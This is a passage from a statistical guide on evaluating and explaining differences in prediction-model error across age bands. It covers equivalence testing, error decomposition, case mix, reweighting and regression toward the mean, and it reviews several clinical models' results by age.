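To show that two bands have similar errors, the evaluator first has to set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. For RMSE, the margin could be a factor of 1.25 in either direction, so that any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 counts as equivalent.

The usual method is TOST (two one-sided tests). One tests whether the ratio is below 1.25, and the other whether it is above 0.80. If both are significant at the 5% level, the bands are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely inside the margin. An interval entirely outside the margin shows a difference that matters, and one that crosses an edge is inconclusive.

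For the two age groups in the BMI study, the published intervals imply an RMSE ratio of 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 1.11. With a margin of 25%, the model's error is equivalent for younger and older teenagers, which is stronger evidence of similar error than a p-value above 0.05. With a margin of 10%, the result is inconclusive. Because the conclusion depends on the margin and the researchers did not set one in advance, this example is only an illustration.

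In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested software that their company, Anterior, sells to help US health insurers decide whether to approve treatments. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance for the difference in error rate, and compared the software's recommendations with those of nurses in 7,166 cases. The software disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of cases for patients aged 22 to 50 and 6.3% for those aged 51 or over. The 95% interval for the difference, −1.7 to +0.7 points, lies well inside the margin, and it stayed inside after they adjusted for the type of treatment.

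Race was harder to assess because only 920 records included it. The unadjusted interval, −4.8 to +3.7 points, was just inside the margin, but the adjusted intervals extended beyond it (one ran from −4.7 to +5.5). Selvaraj and colleagues called the result inconclusive, although no test had found a significant difference.

Their margin is generous, however. With an error rate of about 6%, a gap of 5 points would give one group nearly twice the error rate of the other, and the software would still pass. The narrow interval for age rules out a gap that large, but a margin in percentage points should always be compared with the error rate. For a numeric outcome, the margin can be based on how much error is acceptable for the decision. If a clinic can tolerate an RMSE of up to 3 points on the MMSE, and the model's RMSE is 2.4 for younger patients, the natural limit for the ratio of older to younger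 patients' RMSE is 3/2.4, or 1.25.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than finding a difference of the same size. If the true RMSEs are equal and the residuals are normal, 80% power needs about 172 people per band for a margin of 25% and 943 for a margin of 10%. Equivalence is harder to show when the bands are unequal in size. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) simulated equivalence tests for whether a drug works equally well in two groups of patients. In one setting with a sample size of 800, two one-sided tests (TOST) had 18.5% power with equal groups and 6.5% with unequal ones. Age bands are usually unequal, so an evaluator who wants to show that a model works as well for the oldest people as for everyone else should plan the size of the oldest band first.

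## Finding the cause of a difference

A real gap in error between two age bands can have several causes, and each calls for a different response. Training on more people may help if the training set had few older people, but it won't help if older people's outcomes depend on something nobody measured. Retraining the model and reweighting the test set can narrow down the cause, although neither settles it completely.

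### Noise, model bias and training variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed splitting each group's expected error into three parts. A training procedure would produce a slightly different model from every sample of people, and the split covers all of those models, not just the one in use. It needs two reference points for each person:

- The best prediction is the average outcome of everyone with the same predictors.
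- The average prediction is the mean of what the models from many training samples would predict.

The residual is then a sum of three gaps:

residual = (prediction − average prediction) + (average prediction − best prediction) + (best prediction − outcome)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross products. The cross products average to zero because predictions balance out around their own average, outcomes balance out around the best prediction, and a test person's outcome has no link to the training sample. For each band, this leaves

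expected MSE = training variance + model bias + noise

where each term is the average square of the matching gap. Here is one way that the errors in the memory-test example could divide up:

| | Ages 18 to 39 | Ages 65 or over | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Model bias | 1 | 25 | 24 |
| Training variance | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| MSE | 16 | 81 | 65 |
| RMSE | 4 | 9 | 5 |

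With these figures, unlimited training data would remove at most 17 of the 65 points of difference. A model form that fits older people as well as younger ones would remove another 24. The last 24 points would remain even for the best possible model, which would have an RMSE of 3.5 for the younger band and 6 for the older.

Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups have unequal noise, a model can have equal expected error in both only if it gets more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. In the example, without new predictors, a developer could equalize error in the two bands only by making the predictions for younger people worse. For squared error, if noise is the same for everyone, it cancels out of the difference, and any gap comes from bias or variance.

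Error rates for yes-or-no predictions divide up in a similar way, but variance can lower them. For example, if nine in ten possible models misclassify someone, the other one gets that person right. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the variance for people whom most of the models get wrong, and rescale the noise.

This split differs from the earlier split into mean error and spread. A band's mean error usually comes from model bias, but a model can have large bias and a mean error of zero, for example if it predicts too high for frail 80-year-olds and too low for fit ones. The spread of the residuals includes noise, training variance and any bias that varies from person to person.

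The vocabulary can mislead here. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, uses "bias" for the mean error and "variance" for the spread of the residuals. The method itself is useful for finding the age at which errors change:

1. Sort people by age, subtract the overall mean residual from each residual, and keep a running total.
2. Divide the total by the standard deviation of the residuals times the square root of the number of people. If it ever goes beyond ±1.358, the mean error changes with age (at the 5% level), and the change is probably near the age where the total is furthest from zero.
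3. Subtract the mean residual separately before and after that age, square the results, and repeat the test on the squares. This shows whether the spread changes too.

Suppose that 400 people have residuals with a standard deviation of 5, and the model's predictions, relative to the truth, are 3 points higher for the oldest 100 than for everyone else. The statistic reaches about 2.25, well past the threshold. If the shift affects only the oldest 20, the statistic reaches 0.57 and the test misses the shift, although a planned comparison of those 20 with the rest would give a z of about 2.6. Debelak interprets a larger spread in a group as a sign that the model has learned less about that group, but noise would also produce a larger spread, so the spread does not identify the cause.

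### Estimating each part

Training variance is the easiest part to measure. The evaluator draws about 100 bootstrap resamples of the training set, repeats the whole training procedure on each, including any tuning, and has all the models predict for the same test people. The variance of each person's 100 predictions estimates the training variance for that person, and the average of these variances over a band estimates it for the band. A shortcut is to average each person's 100 predictions, calculate the MSE of these averages over the band, and subtract it from the average MSE of the individual models. If the individual models have an average MSE of 81 in the oldest band and the averaged predictions have an MSE of 61, the training variance is 20.

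Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, used this kind of retraining for yes-or-no predictions. They trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a US dataset about reoffending, and calculated the chance that two of the models would agree about each person. For about half of the people, that chance was below 0.7, meaning at most 82 of the 101 models gave the same answer. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the prediction was in effect a coin toss. Agreement was almost identical for the two racial groups. On the Adult income dataset, the models disagreed more about men than about women. Neither comparison was by age, but the same calculation can be applied to age bands.

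Group learning curves show what more data would bring. The evaluator trains the model on increasingly large random parts of the training set, several times at each size, and plots each band's average error against the number of training people from that band. Chen and colleagues fit this curve to the points:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of people from the group in the training data, α and β describe how fast the error falls as n grows, and δ is the error that would be left with unlimited data. δ consists of noise and any remaining bias.

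These curves are better at predicting the effect of adding a few hundred people than at estimating δ. Suppose a band's MSE is 81 with 100 people in the training set and 70.5 with 200. A curve with β = 1 passes through both points, and so does one with β = 0.5. The two curves predict almost the same RMSE for 400 people, 8.1 and 7.9, but 7.7 and 6.7 for unlimited data. Chen and colleagues saw the same difficulty in simulated data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried a more elaborate curve, with one term for the size of the group and another for the size of the whole training set. For one group of chest X-rays, a fitted coefficient was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746, so the data gave almost no information about its true value.

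Estimating model bias requires comparing models. Two models that use the same predictors have the same noise for the same people, so the noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's error from the other's. Suppose that in one age band a linear model has an MSE of 81, of which 5 is training variance, and a more flexible model has an MSE of 70, of which 12 is training variance. The flexible model's bias is lower by (81 − 5) − (70 − 12) = 18 points. A typical cause of bias in some age bands is a nonlinear relationship between age and the outcome. If memory scores fall slowly until 70 and quickly afterwards, a straight line fitted mostly to younger people will predict too high for the oldest.

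Noise is the hardest part to estimate, and nobody can do it reliably without assumptions about the data. One approach is to find pairs of people with nearly the same predictors. Their outcomes differ almost entirely because of noise, so half the average squared difference between their outcomes is an estimate of the noise. With dozens of predictors, few pairs match closely, so the squared difference also includes real differences between the two people, and the estimate comes out too high.

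### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied these methods to three problems, comparing men and women, ethnic groups, and books by male and female authors. None of the groups were age bands, so the results show how the methods work rather than what causes uneven error by age.

The income model, a random forest that did not use sex as a predictor, predicted whether each of 32,561 people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. Among people who were not high earners, it wrongly labelled 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women as high earners. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in missed high earners shrank by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce this gap to about 4 percentage points, from 6 in the final model, but would leave the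 gap in false alarms at about 8 points.

This part of their analysis is uncertain because the noise estimates depend on the method. The nearest-neighbour method put the lowest achievable error rate at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that noise explains much of the gap. But another standard method gave 0.1% to 4% for men, which is incompatible with the first estimate.

Chen and colleagues also looked for people whose outcomes the predictors explained badly. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men, while in all other occupations the gap was 8 points. They suggest that more detailed job categories might reduce the gap for managers, because the existing predictors may explain men's salaries in these jobs better than women's.

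The intensive care model predicted death in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 adults in Boston, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its error rates differed significantly between five ethnic groups. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates, so the death rate alone does not explain the differences. Among patients whose notes were about cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients recorded as "other". More training data did not seem to help for cancer patients, so the researchers recommended adding predictors such as laboratory results.

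The third model predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the model's MSE on these was 0.358, compared with 0.224 for books by men. The researchers then kept the number of training reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men, so the original gap came largely from the small number of training reviews of books by women.

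The learning curves for the reviews are consistent with this but are weaker evidence than the experiment that changed the number of reviews. Their δ values were 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's, which the researchers take to mean that the two groups have almost the same noise. But if these values were right, a model with unlimited data could predict a stranger's rating to within about 0.03 stars, which is hard to believe.

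### Few training examples at some ages

A small number of training examples does not always explain high error in the oldest band, though it is often the first explanation people suggest, and it is easy to test. Alloula and colleagues took models trained on a general sample and trained them further on 11 datasets of equal size, raising the share of one group in steps from 0% to 100%. Age was one of the attributes they used to define the groups, with a split at 60 for chest X-rays and at 50 for photographs of skin lesions.

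| Change in a group's score as its share rises from 0% to 100% | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy, by age | +0.009 | +0.049 |
| AUROC, by age | +0.003 | +0.044 |
| Balanced accuracy, random groups | 0.000 | −0.010 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people with the condition and for people without it. The changes are slopes of fitted lines, averaged over the two groups. An X-ray model trained in this stage without anyone over 60 was almost as good for that age group as a model trained only on that group. For skin lesions, the age mix mattered. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of each model, it hardly mattered in either dataset.

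Their explanation is that a group's share of the data matters when the model represents that group differently from everyone else. To check this, they compared the model's internal representations of people with the same diagnosis in two groups. The further apart the representations were, the more the scores depended on the mix of groups in the data. An evaluator can make this comparison before collecting any data. The study has limits for age bands because it used only two broad age groups, the models had already seen both groups in earlier training, and the total amount of data was fixed, so every added older person replaced a younger one.

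*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested adding people to intensive care data. It found no statistically significant relationship between the change in a group's AUROC and the number of people added from that group, the group's share of the data, or how similar the added data were to the original. Book reviews and intensive care patients may differ, but together the two results are a good reason to plot a learning curve for the band before paying for more data.

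### Case mix

Case mix, the distribution of health, risk and other predictors within an age band, affects performance scores even if the model is perfect. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues study the best possible model, which gives everyone their true risk. This model generally has different performance scores in groups with different distributions of predictors, even when people with the same predictors have the same risk in every group.

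Take two age bands of 1,000 people and a model that gives everyone exactly the right risk:

| Band | Predicted risk | People | With the event | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | 5% | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Younger | 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Older | 40% | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Older | 60% | 500 | 300 | 200 |

In the younger band there are 275 × 725 = 199,375 pairs of one person with the event and one without. The person with the event has the higher risk in 118,750 of them, and the two risks are equal in 74,375. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.78. In the older band there are 250,000 pairs, of which 90,000 are in the right order and 120,000 are tied, so the AUROC is 0.60. Calibration is perfect in both bands, but the older people have more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank. The RMSE of the predicted risks is 0.39 in the younger band and 0.49 in the older,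 and all of this error is noise.

Heart disease models show the same effect. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a study in which AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of participants' ages. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of ten-year heart risk models, also found that AUROC appeared to rise with the spread of age and fall as the average age rose. Ages spread evenly from 60 to 69 have a standard deviation of about 2.9 years, compared with 11.5 for ages spread evenly from 40 to 79. If the 0.05 figure held over that range, AUROC would be almost 0.09 lower in the narrower band, even with no fault in the model. Differences of that size are common in clinical results. For example, a nursing-home model's AUROC was 0.808 for people under 60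 and 0.717 for those 80 or over.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that a difference in case mix affects different performance measures depending on whether the model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. A prognostic model predicts a future event from its causes, such as a heart attack from cholesterol. If two groups differ only in how common those causes are, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUROC changes. A diagnostic model infers a cause from its effects, such as pneumonia from a fever. If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, the AUROC stays the same but the calibration changes.

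For a prognostic model, a lower AUROC in the oldest band is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and poor calibration is a better reason to investigate. This reasoning assumes that the causes of the outcome work the same way at every age. If high blood pressure is less dangerous at 85 than at 55, a model that does not allow for the difference can be poorly calibrated. Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. AUROC varied more for the prognostic models than for the diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so the comparison is weak evidence.

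### Weighted evaluation

An evaluator can estimate how much of a gap comes from case mix by giving the whole test set the same mix as the band. Pfohl and colleagues do it like this:

1. Choose the facts to hold equal, such as the predictors other than age.
2. Fit a separate model that uses these facts to estimate the chance that a person belongs to the band.
3. Weight everyone in the test set, whatever their age, by that chance. People who resemble the band's members then count for more.
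4. Calculate the weighted score and subtract it from the band's own score, with a bootstrap interval for the difference.

Suppose that a memory-test model has an MSE of 25 for people in good health and 100 for people in poor health. In the whole test set, 20% of people are in poor health, so the overall RMSE is 6.3. In the oldest band, 60% are in poor health. If the whole test set had the same mix as that band, its MSE would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 25 = 70, which is an RMSE of 8.4. If the band's own RMSE is 8.5, its poorer health accounts for nearly all of the gap. If it is 10, something else makes the predictions worse for older people than for younger people in the same health.

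In simulations, weighting by the predictors explained the gap when the groups differed only in their predictors, but generally did not when people with the same predictor values had different risks depending on their group. On Californian census data, with groups based on race and ethnicity, weighting explained more of the differences for a model of income than for a model of public health insurance.

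Weighting is less informative for age than for many other groupings, because many facts are related to age. If the facts in step 1 include age itself, or something that almost reveals it, such as drawing a pension, nearly all the weight will fall on the band's own members. The weighted score will then match the band's score whatever the cause of the gap. A sensible check is to count the people outside the band who have substantial weights.

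A gap that weighting explains may still be avoidable. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighting cannot separate the errors of a poorly fitted model from those that even the best model would make. If the memory-test model predicts poorly for people in poor health at every age, weighting by health will account for the gap in the oldest band, but a better model might still shrink it.

The hardest problem is selection bias, because weighting can only use people who are in the data. Suppose that many people over 80 with poor memory decline to take part in a study. Selection then depends on both age and the outcome. The best model for the participants may be wrong for other people of the same age, and no calculation on the study's own data will show it. If people's chance of taking part depends only on their age or on the model's predictors, the best model for the participants is also the best model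 for those who are missing, although its average score can still change. The evaluator therefore has to find out how people came to be in the dataset.

### Regression toward the mean

Models that estimate age pull their predictions toward the average age, as the brain-age results showed, and there is a simple formula for how far. If the predictions are as good as the predictors allow, the line of predicted age against true age has a slope equal to R². The expected mean error at a given age is then

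mean error = −(1 − R²) × (age − average age)

In *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation*, Arbatskiy, Balandin and colleagues (2026) predicted the ages of 350 adults in Moscow, aged 19.8 to 99.1, from 222 blood proteins. The mean error was +8.95 years for the 64 people aged 18 to 24 and −10.29 years for the 69 people aged 75 or over. R² was 0.704 and the average age was 54.4. If the two bands had average ages of about 22 and 82, the formula for regression toward the mean gives errors of +9.6 and −8.2 years, so this effect would account for most of the pattern.

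This cause does not explain the whole difference. The 15 men aged 75 or over had a mean error of −17.65 years (95% interval −23.11 to −11.64), which implies a mean of about −8.2 for the 54 women of that age. The women's error matches the formula's prediction, but the men's is roughly double. Another cause probably affects the older men, perhaps their small number in the training data, though 15 people are too few to be sure.

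*Beyond Feature Reliability* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated age from brain scans of 480 people aged 36 to 85. Its model had an R² of 0.66 and a slope of 0.67, while a simpler model had 0.62 for both. With a slope of 0.67 and an average age of 58, the model will underestimate an 80-year-old's age by about seven years on average.

To check for this effect, the evaluator can group people by predicted age as well as true age. If a model is well calibrated, people with a predicted age of 75, for example, are about 75 on average. If the mean error disappears when people are grouped by predicted age, regression toward the mean explains it. If the error remains, the model has an avoidable fault.

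Outcomes that are merely correlated with age behave similarly if age is not among the predictors. Suppose memory scores fall by an average of 10 points from the youngest band to the oldest, and the other predictors account for only 6 of those points. The model's mean error (predicted minus actual score) will then be 4 points higher in the oldest band than in the youngest. Including age as a predictor removes this shift by letting the model learn each band's average, but this isn't possible when age is the outcome being predicted.

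The direction of the error also helps identify its cause. Older people usually score lower on the MMSE, so regression toward the mean would make their predicted scores too high. Jannati and colleagues' model predicted scores 2.25 points too low for people in their eighties in the external data, so this error must have another cause. Since it did not appear in data from the original study, the relationship between the predictors and the score may differ between the two groups of participants.

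### Worse labels and missing predictors

Errors in the recorded outcomes, or labels, make a model look worse than it is. Random label errors add their variance to the MSE. Suppose a model predicts people's true memory scores with an RMSE of 4 at every age. If a single test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points in younger people and 6 points in older people, the measured RMSE will be 5 for the younger band and 7.2 for the older, even though the model is equally good for both.

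Testing some people in each band twice, a short time apart, shows how much random error the test results contain. The standard deviation of the differences between the two results, divided by √2, estimates the random error of one result. Subtracting the square of this value from the band's MSE gives an estimate of the model's MSE against the true scores.

Repeat tests do not detect errors that are the same every time. If some older people score badly on a spoken memory test because they cannot hear the questions, they will score badly again a week later. A model trained on these results will learn to predict the low scores, and its error will look small. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of measurement bias from the data without knowing how it arises. The direct way to find it is to compare some of the labels with a better measurement, such as a written test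 or a specialist's diagnosis.

Predictors can also be less reliable or less complete at some ages. Chang and colleagues had four scans of each person from a single visit, and their simpler model's predictions for the same person differed by 2.86 years on average between scans. Comparing these differences across age bands would show whether noisier scans contribute to the error for older people. Arbatskiy and colleagues had no data on body mass index, smoking, medication or other illnesses, any of which could make older people's proteins harder to interpret. They also replaced missing protein values with the training set median. If a protein rises with age, a median from people of all ages is too low for an 85-year-old, which can add to the error in the oldest band.

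A more serious problem with their study was that the laboratory measured the samples in 27 batches, and the participants' ages differed strongly between batches. A model given only the order in which the samples were measured predicted age with an MAE of 3.98 years, compared with 8.93 for the protein model. When the researchers tested the protein model on batches left out of its training data, its MAE rose to between 10.56 and 11.87 years. If one clinic or machine handles most of the older people in a study, a gap in error between age bands may really be a gap between clinics or machines. Comparing the bands within each clinic separates the two, provided that each clinic had participants of all ages.

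### An order for the checks

The checks below start with those that take the least work. A difference can have more than one cause, so the remaining checks are still needed after a positive result.

1. **Count the people and trace the data.** For each band, list the number of training people, the share of missing values for each predictor, and the clinics, machines and dates that the data came from. If one clinic supplied most of a band, compare the bands within clinics before going further.
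2. **Split the gap into mean error and spread.** If most of it is mean error, look at steps 3 and 7 first. If most of it is spread, any of the other causes is possible.
3. **Check for regression toward the mean.** If the outcome is age, compare each band's mean error with the formula. A match means that the shift reflects weak predictors rather than a fault specific to that age. If the outcome only tracks age, see whether adding age as a predictor removes the shift.
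4. **Reweight the test set.** If the weighted score matches the band's score, the band's case mix explains the gap. Then check whether a better model could still reduce the error for the kind of people who are common in the band. If the scores differ, the model does worse for this band than for similar people of other ages.
5. **Measure some labels twice.** If subtracting the random label error closes the gap, the model may be equally good in both bands. If a sample of labels disagrees systematically with a better measurement, the error scores for that band are unreliable, even if they look good.
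6. **Retrain the model 100 times and draw learning curves.** High training variance and a curve that is still falling mean that more data from the band would probably help. A flat curve means that it would not, at least for this model and these predictors.
7. **Try a more flexible model.** If its error in the band is clearly lower after allowing for training variance, the original model had too much bias there. If several quite different models all reach about the same error, model bias is less likely, although they could all share a weakness.
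8. **Treat what remains as noise, provisionally.** Look within the band for groups with especially large errors, such as people with a particular illness, and collect one or two new predictors for a small sample of them. If the error falls, some of the noise was missing information. If it doesn't, the outcome may really be harder to predict at that age, and the choice is between accepting the higher error and limiting the model's use.

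## Results by age for clinical models

The clinical evaluations described here, all from 2025 and 2026, reported scores by age, but most were not designed to explain the gaps. In several, AUROC falls as patients get older. They differ in how much it falls, whether other measures also worsen with age, and which causes their data can rule out.

### Deaths in intensive care

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements...*, predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within 30 days of entering intensive care. Their models used information from the first six hours, mainly vital signs and laboratory results. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital that includes only adults in its intensive care records. The researchers trained the models on 45,756 patients and tested them on 9,806 others, of whom 1,042 died.

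| Age band | Patients | Death rate | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPRC | Mean predicted risk minus death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.955 (0.942 to 0.968) | 0.647 | +0.4 points |
| 50 to 64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.901 (0.881 to 0.918) | 0.568 | 0.0 points |
| 65 to 79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.878 (0.860 to 0.895) | 0.548 | −0.5 points |
| 80 or over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.853 (0.829 to 0.875) | 0.601 | −0.3 points |

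The AUROC gap of 0.10 between the youngest and oldest bands is more than seven times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance. More than half of the gap is between the first two bands. The model does unusually well for people under 50, and its AUROC declines gradually after that. The drops from 50–64 to 65–79 and from 65–79 to 80 or over each have a p-value of about 0.08.

A shortage of older patients in the training data is unlikely to explain why the model ranks patients least accurately at age 80 and over. The researchers split the patients at random, so the training set should have contained about 8,600 people in that band, including about 1,500 who died, compared with about 9,200 people and 500 deaths at ages 18 to 49. The model therefore had more deaths to learn from in the older band.

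The high death rate among people aged 80 or over does not by itself explain their low AUROC either. The 1,826 patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown had almost the same death rate, 16.7%, but the AUROC for them was 0.914.

The study could not separate the remaining causes. Older patients may have more similar risks, which would make them harder to rank even for a perfect model. Their deaths may also depend more on factors missing from the first six hours of data, such as later decisions to limit treatment. Ismukhamedova and colleagues describe the subgroup results as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons.

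AUPRC, however, is higher at 80 or over than at 50 to 64, because it rises with the death rate. Calibration is good on average, with the mean predicted risk within half a percentage point of the death rate in every band, but a small average gap can hide errors at high risk. Across all ages, a version of the model that used only the structured records underestimated risk by 3 percentage points for the 10% of patients with the highest predictions. Many people aged 80 or over are probably in that group, since they die most often.

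### One model for 1,443 predictions

*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a medical language model that combines laboratory values, heart tracings and summaries of similar past patients. It predicts 1,443 yes-or-no outcomes for emergency department patients. Of these outcomes, 1,428 are diagnoses recorded at discharge, and the other 15 concern deterioration, admission to intensive care, and death.

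| Age band | Patients | Event rate in the test records | AUROC (95% interval) | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 1,028 | 0.27 | 0.928 (0.887 to 0.948) | 0.096 |
| 40 to 54 | 1,073 | 0.42 | 0.924 (0.905 to 0.936) | 0.115 |
| 55 to 69 | 1,938 | 0.52 | 0.897 (0.875 to 0.914) | 0.138 |
| 70 to 84 | 1,598 | 0.57 | 0.887 (0.860 to 0.906) | 0.136 |
| 85 or over | 719 | 0.60 | 0.868 (0.825 to 0.892) | 0.173 |

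For each question, the researchers kept every patient for whom the answer was yes and drew an equal number at random from the rest, so these event rates are not those of real emergency patients. Older people have more diagnoses, so they supply more of the positive answers. The calibration errors were measured on the same balanced sample, and a hospital using the model would see different ones. The number of records does not explain why calibration error rises with age, since the youngest and oldest bands are similar in size (30,289 and 35,038 records).

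Shafiq and colleagues compared age bands by checking whether their intervals overlapped. The only two intervals that did not overlap were those for ages 40 to 54 and 85 or over. In a calculation from the published intervals, that pair is also the only one of the ten to pass the Holm–Bonferroni correction, with a p-value of about 0.003. The evidence for a decline is weaker than the ordering of the five scores suggests.

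Shafiq and colleagues also examined whether case mix could account for the gaps. Across subgroups defined by age, sex and ethnicity, AUROC had a correlation of −0.78 with the event rate. They excluded Hispanic and Latino patients from that calculation. This group had the lowest AUROC (0.82), with a middling event rate (0.43) and a very wide interval. Including them weakens the correlation to about −0.32. The researchers rightly say that the association fits case mix but doesn't establish it as the cause.

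Differences in the mix of questions between bands could also produce the decline. Each patient under 40 contributes about 29 records to the test, and each patient aged 85 or over about 49. Older and younger people have different conditions, and some are easier to predict than others. Comparing the bands on each question separately would show how much of the decline comes from the mix.

PRISM's test data also come from MIMIC-IV, so this decline and the one in intensive care both describe patients at the same Boston hospital and are not independent confirmations.

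### Daily function in nursing homes

The Computational Barthel Index Tool predicts whether a person needs help with nine daily activities, such as bathing, eating and walking, or will need it up to a year later. Its developers trained it on US veterans, 97% of them men. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, researchers applied it unchanged to 843,836 nursing-home patients, most of them women, with an average age of about 80.

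The tool has two versions, one of which uses an earlier assessment of the person's function. The table gives AUROC averaged over the nine activities.

| Age band | Current need, with earlier assessment | Need in 12 months, with earlier assessment | Current need, without it | Need in 12 months, without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 60 | 0.954 | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.622 |
| 60 to 64 | 0.943 | 0.782 | 0.675 | 0.597 |
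| 65 to 69 | 0.935 | 0.762 | 0.661 | 0.580 |
| 70 to 74 | 0.932 | 0.750 | 0.658 | 0.577 |
| 75 to 79 | 0.933 | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.576 |
| 80 or over | 0.939 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.581 |

Only one of these columns, the source of the drop from 0.81 to 0.72, falls steadily from the youngest band to the oldest. The same version of the tool shows almost identical drops for predictions three and six months ahead. For current need, AUROC is lowest at 70 to 74 and then rises slightly. Without an earlier assessment, the 12-month predictions are not far above chance in any age band, so the low scores matter more than the 0.04 gap between the youngest and oldest bands.

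An earlier assessment therefore helps the tool identify current need at every age, but it predicts need in the following year less well for older people. Their function may change less predictably, which would make the outcome noisier. They may also be more alike in how much help they will need, which would lower AUROC through case mix. The published scores fit both explanations.

The study is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the main decline, and the researchers found significant age differences for all nine activities. The ± figures beside their scores are standard deviations across the activities, not confidence intervals. A shortage of older veterans in the training data is a doubtful explanation for the decline. The veterans' average age was 72, with a standard deviation of 12, so the training data must have included many people over 80. Women made up only 3% of the veterans,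 yet the 12-month AUROC with an earlier assessment was slightly higher for women (0.747) than for men (0.734).

The age bands may also differ in ways other than age, such as the share of patients with cancer. The data link nursing-home records to a cancer registry, and 62.5% of the patients had cancer. AUROC was a little lower for these patients, so a band with more of them could have a lower AUROC for that reason.

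### Lung damage on chest X-rays

*Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from a competition. Each model estimates the mRALE score, a scale from 0 to 24 that radiologists use to rate how badly COVID-19 has affected the lungs. The test set had one X-ray from each of 814 patients.

The measure was quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 when the model and the radiologists always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. The nine models scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on all patients.

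The researchers compared each age band with the largest one, the 192 patients aged 50 to 64. All nine models except the competition winner had significantly worse agreement at ages 75 to 84 (89 patients), at 85 or over (33 patients), or at both.

The nine teams came from four countries and trained their models on varied data, so a fault in one training set cannot explain the pattern. But every model was tested on the same 122 older patients. A few X-rays that are hard to read, or that the radiologists scored wrongly, would lower all nine kappas. The researchers made no correction for multiple comparisons and note that the smaller groups gave them little statistical power.

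Kappa has the same weakness as R² when the groups differ. It compares the squared disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which depends on how widely the scores vary within the group. Older patients tended to have more severe disease, so their scores were distributed differently. RMSE in mRALE points would show whether the models actually made larger errors for these patients.

Drukker and colleagues also converted the scores to a yes-or-no result, with more than 4 points meaning moderate or severe disease, and counted any gap in sensitivity of more than 10 percentage points as bias. Seven of the nine models showed such a gap for patients aged 29 or under, and five did for those aged 85 or over. In these cases the models tended to miss more moderate and severe disease than they did at ages 50 to 64. The largest gap was 26 percentage points, for the youngest patients, with an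 interval from 9 to 48.

A fixed limit of 10 points is hard to apply to small bands. If 15 of the 33 oldest patients had moderate or severe disease and a model detected 85% of such cases, the standard error of its sensitivity would be about 9 points, so the gap could easily exceed the limit by chance. The researchers also averaged the sizes of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, and eight of the nine models exceeded the limit on that measure for patients aged 85 or over. As in the BMI study, ignoring the signs of the gaps means that random variation pushes the result upward, most of all in the smallest band.

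The choice of measure changed which of the top two models looked fairer. The winner had no significant gap in kappa for any group, by age or otherwise, but it exceeded the limit for three groups on each of the other measures. The runner-up had one gap in kappa and none on the other measures.

### Metabolic syndrome

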